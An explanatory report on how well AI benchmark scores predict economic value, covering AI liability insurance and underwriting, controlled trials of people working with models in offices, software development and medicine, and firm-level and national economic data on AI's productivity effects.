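Insurers can cope with frequent losses more easily than with simultaneous ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, for an expected total of $10 million. If the losses are independent, $20 million is enough to pay all claims in more than 99% of years. If all the firms use the same model and the losses come from one shared fault, the expected total is the same, but insurers face a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

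Shared faults are a realistic concern because, according to Trout and colleagues, three developers account for over 80% of the models that businesses use. Human professionals rarely make the same mistake at the same time, which is another reason an insurer might prefer a less accurate person to a more accurate model. Benchmark scores can't reflect this difference because they measure one model at a time.

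Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI insurance policies exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations and outages. This would keep insurers solvent but remove much of what a deployer might want to insure. It could also lead to disputes, since it is often impossible to tell without detailed logs whether the model or the deployer's set-up caused an error.

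### What underwriters ask for

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, needs to know about the whole system. Trout and colleagues list questions such as whether the agent deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends, who oversees it and how often people override it. They also suggest asking for test records, incident logs and evidence that the staff in charge understand the system. Their report comes from an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), working with people from other insurers, universities and AI developers, and it is partly a proposal for how underwriting should work. It describes four kinds of test:

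| Test | What it measures | Use in underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How a model compares with others on standard tasks | Rough sorting and following trends |
| Performance evaluation | How often this system fails in its expected use | Estimating frequency |
| Red teaming | How badly it fails when people try to break it | Estimating the worst losses |
| Chaos testing | Whether a fault in one part spreads | Checking systems with several agents |

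Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments" that are less useful for pricing a particular system. GPQA is an extreme case, because two firms that use the same model have the same GPQA score even if one lets its agent issue refunds and the other uses it only to summarise internal documents.

Their pricing formula multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability per use and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's features, the sector and the risk of simultaneous losses, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Suppose a customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 20,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $2,000. The expected loss is $100,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.25 for simultaneous losses raises it to $120,000. Dividing by 0.8 for a 20% profit margin gives a premium of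 $150,000, or 15 cents per conversation. A real premium would also cover the insurer's running costs.

Paying 15 cents per conversation for insurance is a minor expense if the agent saves the company $3 per conversation, but it makes the agent unprofitable if the saving is only 10 cents. The one-in-20,000 probability is the hardest figure to obtain. Insurers usually estimate such figures from past claims, but claims involving older models may be a poor guide to current ones. Trout and colleagues therefore propose using performance evaluations until better claims data exist.

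### Does liability slow adoption?

The best-known survey evidence is suggestive but doesn't separate liability from other concerns about errors. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Leaders might worry about these even if nobody could sue them, since errors also waste time and annoy customers. In another survey, over 90% wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. That shows demand for cover, but people often don't buy what they say they would pay for.

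AIUC estimates that a lack of insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in GDP over a decade. It got this figure by taking an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4% in ten years and lowering the country's score for AI readiness, not by observing firms. On AIUC's own assumptions, 5.4% is worth nearly $2 trillion, so it is in effect assuming that poor insurance would remove about a tenth of the gain. AIUC sells this kind of insurance, so it would benefit if firms believed the estimate.

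Business spending on leading AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, while most insurance policies still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI errors. This suggests that liability isn't blocking AI adoption in general. It could still keep AI out of particular uses, such as medical decisions, where one error can be very expensive. A convincing study of liability's effect on adoption would compare similar firms that faced different liability rules or had different access to insurance, but none of these surveys did.

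There is a good argument that liability can speed adoption if insurers put a price on it. Suppose an AI system would earn a small firm $150,000 a year but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is only $50,000, but the firm can't risk bankruptcy, so it doesn't use the system. If an insurer covers the loss for $75,000, the firm pays more than the expected loss but can use the system and keep the other $75,000.

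Trout and colleagues give historical examples, such as electric utilities that refused to invest in nuclear power until insurance limited their possible losses. But the US Congress also capped the industry's liability in 1957, so that example supports limits on liability as much as insurance. Insurance can also make firms less careful, unless the insurer checks their safeguards and charges more for weak ones.

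### Measurements more useful than accuracy

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but insurers need to know how many errors get through and what they cost. Consider two systems that each handle 1,000 tasks:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Errors | 20 | 50 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 50% | 96% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 2 |
| Loss at $10,000 per error | $100,000 | $20,000 |

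System A is more accurate but causes five times the loss, because its errors are harder to notice.

To estimate severity, an insurer needs the range of possible losses, including the worst plausible one, because an average doesn't show whether there is a small chance of a ruinous loss. Red teaming helps identify the worst plausible losses. The cost of similar human mistakes is also useful, because a data breach, for example, costs roughly the same whether an employee or an AI agent causes it.

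A deployer should estimate how often its system makes errors by testing it on tasks from its own business. For example, an airline could run its chatbot on several thousand past customer questions, including long conversations, and count the answers that contradict its policy. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the policy changed.

Trout and colleagues' formula has no separate term for detectability, although their questions about human oversight are relevant to it. How often reviewers override a model is hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that the model is good or that nobody is reading its output carefully. A deployer could find out which by secretly adding known errors to a sample of outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss half of the planted errors, the insurer should assume that they miss at least half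 of the real ones, which may be less obvious.

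## Controlled trials of people working with AI models

Many firms that buy a model give it to their employees, who decide what to ask it and what to do with the answer. Researchers call the resulting change in the speed or quality of a person's work "uplift". The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which people are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. If the groups are large, they will be alike in most other ways, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the model.

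Most of these trials compare people using one AI model with people using none. They can show that a model helps, but to find out whether a better model helps more, researchers have to give different models to different people.

### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a controlled trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task from their own profession, either unaided or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. In one task, data analysts judged whether a new checkout page had led more of a grocery site's visitors to buy. In another, managers corrected a junior colleague's report on investing in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15, or $30 if experienced people in their field rated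 the work at least 5 out of 7.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 15%. A tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was associated with a 6.3% cut in time per task, but that result could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

The 8% reflects both the difference between newer and older models and the difference between having a model and having none, because Merali counted people who worked unaided as if they had a model from November 2022. The compute estimate includes only people who had a model, so it is the cleaner test of whether better models save more time. Its 95% interval runs from a 16% fall to a 6% rise.

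Gains were much larger on analytical tasks than on what Merali calls agentic tasks, which require several steps and outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet:

| Effect of having a model | Analytical tasks | Tasks needing several tools |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$1.58 | +$0.34 |
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | +$0.83 | +$0.18 |
| Grade out of 7 | +0.82 | +0.27 |

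None of the gains in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the participants had a text-only chat window, so they had to move figures out of documents and build the charts themselves. An agent that opens files and edits spreadsheets might now do much better on these tasks.

Earnings per minute can also make the time savings look larger than they are. Merali reports that, across all tasks, a model raised earnings per minute, excluding bonuses, by 81%, but average time fell by 143 seconds, or about 9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The figures differ because a few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute. Two people who each take 27.5 minutes on a $15 task earn 55 cents a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 50, their average time is the same, but their average earnings are $1.65 a minute.

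The percentage gain also depends on the baseline. The 81% figure uses a baseline of 69 cents a minute, the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Such a constant normally describes one reference group. The control group's unadjusted average was 98 cents a minute, and the gain is 50% when calculated from unadjusted figures.

Merali uses the 81% figure to project that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The same calculation gives a gain of less than 8% if it starts from the 9% fall in average time.

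Among the participants, 79% had worked in their field for at least three years. But Merali recruited most of them online, and they spent less than an hour on a fictional company's problem. They had no colleagues to consult and no history with the client, so the results may not carry over to projects that last weeks.

### Why better models did not produce better work

Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and experts graded that work by the same standard. People averaged 3.52 out of 7 without a model and 4.34 with one, and the average for people using a model stayed near 4.35 whichever model they had. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6.

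People improved on the work of weak models, which earned 3.3 to 3.7 on its own, but made the strongest models' work worse. The estimated trend in the grades for users' work is close to zero, and its 95% interval excludes a gain of half a point per tenfold increase, so most of the models' improvement did not carry over to the finished work.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. If every answer is either right or wrong,

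final accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the model's accuracy, s is the share of its right answers that the user makes wrong, and r is the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects. Suppose a user makes 10% of right answers wrong and corrects 40% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the final accuracy is 70%, ten points higher than the model's own. If the model is right 90% of the time, the final accuracy is 85%, which is five points lower. To improve on the 90% model, a user must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

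But the final accuracy still rises from 70% to 85% when this person gets the better model. In general, a share 1 − s − r of the model's improvement reaches the result, which is 50% here. For the result to stay flat, as it did in Merali's experiment, either s and r must add up to 1, or users must spoil a larger share of the model's right answers as it improves. If s and r add up to 1, the final answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the model was right.

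Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work meets their own standard. The bonus required a 5, which gave them a reason to go further, but they may not have recognised work that deserved a 5. They may also have given the model only part of the brief. The average grades can't separate these explanations.

Even if users know that a model is usually better than they are, they also need some sign of when it is wrong, such as a source they can check or a figure that contradicts what they know. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a person and a model together generally can't outperform the better of the two working alone if the rule for combining their answers considers only each one's overall accuracy.

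Some people are also better at working with a model than their unaided work would suggest. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well people solve problems alone and with AI, and found that the two are distinct skills. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people worked with AI but not how well they worked alone. Two firms with the same model and equally good specialists could therefore see different gains.

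### Developers working on their own code

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with people who knew their work extremely well, unlike Merali's participants, who had never seen their tasks before. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated the benefit to their speed by about 40 percentage points.

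METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

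A trial can miss most of AI's benefit when developers hold back tasks. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a developer had two tasks like that and eight others that take 5 hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, or by nearly half. If the developer submitted only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

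*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, and AI would probably have sped up the tasks they held back more than the ones they submitted.

METR thinks the estimates are more likely too low than too high, and that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026. But some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their hours hard to count. Others said the quality of their code differed between the two conditions. Saving time is also worth less if reviewers reject the code, as they often did in METR's merge study.

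Newer evidence points to larger gains, but it comes from a survey rather than a trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and they typically said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

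Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three language models how long an experienced engineer would need to make each accepted change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, up from 2% (only two days) a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

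The results of earlier field trials of coding assistants also differ. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites some that found no significant change in the number of code changes merged and one that found a significant increase. Studies of coding assistants may differ partly because they use different measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across these studies, while a typical study used only five.

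### Members of the public asking for medical advice

Medical trials show more clearly where a model's knowledge is lost when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing symptoms and asked them to name possible causes and choose one of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

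When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. Their choice of response was no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a rate of roughly 47%.

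Information got lost at two points. The first loss, about 26 percentage points on average, shows in how often the models themselves named a relevant condition:

| Relevant condition named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss came largely from what people told the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about. The full scenario is a somewhat unrealistic standard for comparison, since no patient would type out anything as complete and orderly. Command R+ did worst of the three models with the full scenario but best in conversation, although its lead could be due to chance.

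The second loss was larger, at least 34 points, and came from what users took from the models' answers. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but users included one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of those were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's list. Users who don't know medicine have little basis for choosing, and confident wording doesn't help them. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident.

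The models also made mistakes that a user could hardly detect. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have revealed the problem, using 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

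Simulated patients were not much better as a test. Language models playing the user named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success rates on each scenario also predicted little about which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use simulated customers, such as τ-bench and CRMArena-Pro.

These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones may produce better questions. The participants also weren't ill, so they could answer a follow-up question only by rereading the scenario, whereas a real patient could check how they feel. The study is therefore better evidence of how information gets lost than of how often today's patients make mistakes.

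### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, designed a tool called AI Consult that avoids some of these losses. It reads the notes a clinician types into the patient's record, so the clinician doesn't have to decide what to ask it. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

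In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Penda assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use it. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 49% of their visits had a treatment error, compared with about 57% for clinicians without the tool.

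OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians often ignored the alerts at first, and in the first month the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues explain it and showed clinicians how often they left serious alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% for clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% for those who couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they seem to have learned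 from it.

Penda used GPT-4o throughout and valued a quick answer more than better performance on hard medical questions. A slow reply could arrive after the clinician had explained the treatment or the patient had left for the pharmacy. A model with a higher GPQA score could therefore have been worth less here if it took longer to answer.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI decision support helped patients get better. The trial covered 16 Penda clinics, with 103 randomly assigned clinicians and 9,691 patients. It was one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

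The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Most patients in primary care recover whatever their clinician does, which leaves little room for a tool to show a benefit.

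The clinicians with AI wrote better notes, and their diagnoses and treatment plans were more often appropriate. But they often overruled good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

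In the trial, running the model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with AI (95% interval, 4 to 25 cents). The savings may therefore cover the cost of running the model, but these figures exclude the cost of building the tool, integrating it with the record system and training staff. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

### Testing a tool in service

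A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had clearer results, partly because the AI's task was narrower. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI reads images and is not a language model, so it has no GPQA score.

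The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If a tenth of the examinations scored 10, each would need 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, or 45% fewer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

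Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI didn't cause more false alarms. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure.

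The trial tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists' decisions, and follow-up of up to two years showed what they had missed. It also directly measured the labour saved. A test of the AI on stored images could have measured its accuracy, but not whether a single radiologist would read an image carefully after seeing a low risk score.

### From a test score to uplift

None of these trials measured whether people gain more from a model with a higher GPQA score. Merali comes closest among the trials of paid tasks, but compared the models by release date and training compute. Bean and colleagues compared exam scores with users' results and found almost no relationship, but they tested only three models, too few to show much about how well such scores rank models.

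*ChatBench* (2025) makes a more direct comparison using questions from MMLU, an older and broader multiple-choice exam. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. When people worked with the models, the gap shrank to 9 points if they asked the model straight away, and to 5 points if they first answered the question themselves. People still did better with the better model, but by only 20% to 36% of the gap between the models alone. At that rate, a model with a two-point lead on an exam would raise its users' scores by about half a point more than its rival would.

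Merali's estimate that a year of AI progress saves 8% of the time on an office task can be roughly converted into GPQA points. OpenAI's models rose from 31% on GPQA Diamond with GPT-3.5 to 86% with GPT-5, or about 20 points a year. At that rate, a two-point difference corresponds to a time saving of about 0.8%, or 12 seconds on a 26-minute task. This assumes that GPQA scores and time savings rise together at a steady rate, which nobody has established.

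Such a small difference would also be very hard to detect, because working times vary widely from person to person. If the logarithms of these times have a standard deviation of 0.5, a trial would need about 60,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8% difference. A firm choosing between two leading models would learn more from a small trial on its own work, where one model may be much faster, fit better with the firm's software or make mistakes that staff can spot more easily.

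## What company and national economic data show

A firm can run a trial on its own work to find out whether a model helps its staff. Company and national data cover both those who buy AI models and those who don't, so in principle they could show whether higher benchmark scores lead to more money or output. Since 2023, the best GPQA scores have risen almost to the maximum, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Apart from the revenue of the companies that sell the models, most economic measures of AI's benefits have changed far less.

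Comparing these trends can't show that one predicts another, because almost everything connected with AI has grown since 2023, including data centres' electricity use.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is the most direct sign that customers want a product. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. In September, many outlets had reported $70 billion, which counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios.

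Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than they gain. If a firm pays $1 million for a model, the developer's revenue rises by $1 million whether the model saves the firm $800,000 or $5 million. Customers who keep renewing presumably think they gain, but many are still experimenting.

Estimates of business adoption vary widely. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a figure of 88% for organisations in a different survey. TechInformed attributes a similar gap, between 18% and 78%, to firm size, because the lower figure counts every firm equally and the higher one weights firms by employment. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of US firms but only 26.6% of employment.

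Firm size can't easily explain the whole gap. If every firm with 50 or more workers used AI, about 14% of smaller firms would also have to use it for the overall rate to reach 18%, and the employment-weighted rate would be 77%. The two figures are therefore consistent only if practically every larger firm uses AI. In early 2024, weighting the Census figure by employment raised it only from 5% to 9%. Differences in the questions and respondents probably explain much of the rest of the gap.

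None of these rates measures how much a firm uses AI. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations deploying agents was still in single digits in nearly all business functions. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US financial executives. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, about the price of a $30-a-month subscription for each worker. The median large firm expected to spend $258.

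### What executives report

The largest survey of AI's effects on firms covers nearly 6,000 of them in four countries. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), put the same questions to senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks, which helped them reach real executives without paying for answers. Productivity here means sales per employee:

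| Country | Firms using AI | No productivity effect in the past three years | Expected gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |

On average, executives put the gain so far at 0.29% and expected another 1.4% in three years. They also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while US employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

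These averages are less precise than they look, because executives chose from five broad answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. An executive who suspected a gain of 0.5% might well have chosen "no impact". If the true average among those who chose "no impact" was 0.5%, the overall gain so far would be about 0.7%.

The 12% of firms that expect a large gain account for more than half of the forecast. At an average gain of 7.5%, they contribute 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% total. If their gains averaged 15% instead, the forecast would rise to 2.3%.

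Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives have forecast their companies' sales and staffing well. That makes the sample more credible, but a manager who can predict next year's sales may have little idea how much AI contributes to them.

AI can have large effects on single tasks and still have small effects on whole firms. US employees in a companion survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, and the executives averaged 1.5 hours. If the employees worked 25% faster during those 1.8 hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by about 1.1%.

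Baslandze and colleagues asked different questions and found larger gains. They took the change in revenue that executives attributed to AI and subtracted the change in employment, which gave a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025 alone and an expected gain of 1.8% in 2026. The US firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, so a survey's design can affect the estimated gain more than a year of AI progress does.

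When asked directly about output per worker, the same financial executives reported larger gains for 2025, about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue will catch up, and note that these answers closely match the gains implied by the executives' forecasts for 2026. But the executives may be too optimistic, like the developers in METR's study, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

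Gains to individual firms can also exceed the gain to the national economy. In this survey, the gains were associated mostly with developing products and reaching customers rather than cutting costs. If one insurer uses AI to win customers from another, its revenue per worker rises, but national output may not change.

The most recent figure comes from the Bank of England's November report, quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). British firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5% over three years, up from an estimate of just under 0.3% about a year earlier. An increase of about 0.2 points in a year is real progress, but these firms had expected 1.9% over three years, or about 0.6 points a year.

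Time spent checking AI output may be one of the limits on productivity gains. A June 2026 survey by the European Central Bank found that 56% of people who used AI at work got more done, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Among those who didn't, the most common reason was extra time spent on review.

Companies give investors a more upbeat picture. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though AI's effect isn't clear in national data. Companies choose what to mention on these calls, so the trend may partly reflect what investors like to hear.

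### Danish payroll records

Surveys of executives depend on the executives' impressions, but Denmark's tax authorities record every employee's pay and hours each month, so researchers can check whether people who use AI have fared differently. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to these records. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could help with, including accounting, software development and teaching.

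Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change for chatbot users) − (change for non-users)

If users' pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner a month and non-users' from 38,000 to 39,900, both rose by 5% and the estimated effect is zero. Comparing growth rates removes fixed differences between the groups, such as users already being better paid. It assumes that both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

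The study estimated that effects on pay and hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and it rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that encouraged their use.

Work changed in other ways. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided their own chatbots and training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active programmes had taken on new tasks such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere.

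The study is the best evidence on what workers have gained in pay, but it doesn't measure what firms have gained. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers saved 3% of their time on average and found that little of this saving reached wages. If a tenth of a 3% saving went into pay, wages would rise by 0.3%, too little for the study to detect. The rest could have gone into profits, better service or work of little value. The researchers had firms' financial results only up to 2022, so they couldn't tell where it went.

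The payroll data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues more generally that findings from current data are weak evidence about the future.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Many articles repeat a much gloomier figure, such as ITPro, which writes that MIT research found that 95% of AI pilots failed to deliver productivity gains. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

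NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They then estimated how many organisations reached each stage:

| Stage | General chatbots | Tools built for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

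The famous 95% figure counts every organisation outside the table's bottom right-hand cell, including the 80% that never piloted such a tool. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded, or 5% of all organisations. The same calculation gives a success rate of four in five for general chatbots.

A task-specific tool counted as a success in this table only if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool counted as a failure may still have produced some return. A tool that saved every employee ten minutes a week, for example, could easily miss that standard. NANDA relied on interviews and did not examine company accounts.

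The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them, and the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. The report also recommended agents that learn and remember, which are close to what NANDA works on. It is still plausible that most pilots of specialised tools stall, but the 5% figure is very weak evidence of how often companies profit from AI.

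### Data-centre spending and national output

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Building data centres creates demand for construction and equipment, whether or not the models prove useful. Using AI can also let people produce more in the same time, and GPQA scores could help predict only this second effect.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the size of the first with the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026. But GDP counts only what a country produces:

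GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because its price is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went to imports, which leaves a contribution of about 0.3% of GDP. The stock market boom also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the remaining investment and the extra consumer spending raised GDP by about 0.6%, though Furman stresses that this estimate comes from a single model.

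The estimate deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large", so it would still be 0.3% if the new data centres stood idle. Higher demand also pushes up prices. The New York Fed (2026) finds that higher costs from AI investment are already raising the prices of consumer electronics.

US productivity growth has picked up. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford economist's argument that this growth doubled in 2025 because firms are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI. Carollo and colleagues disagree about the cause, because most of the pickup came before generative AI was widespread.

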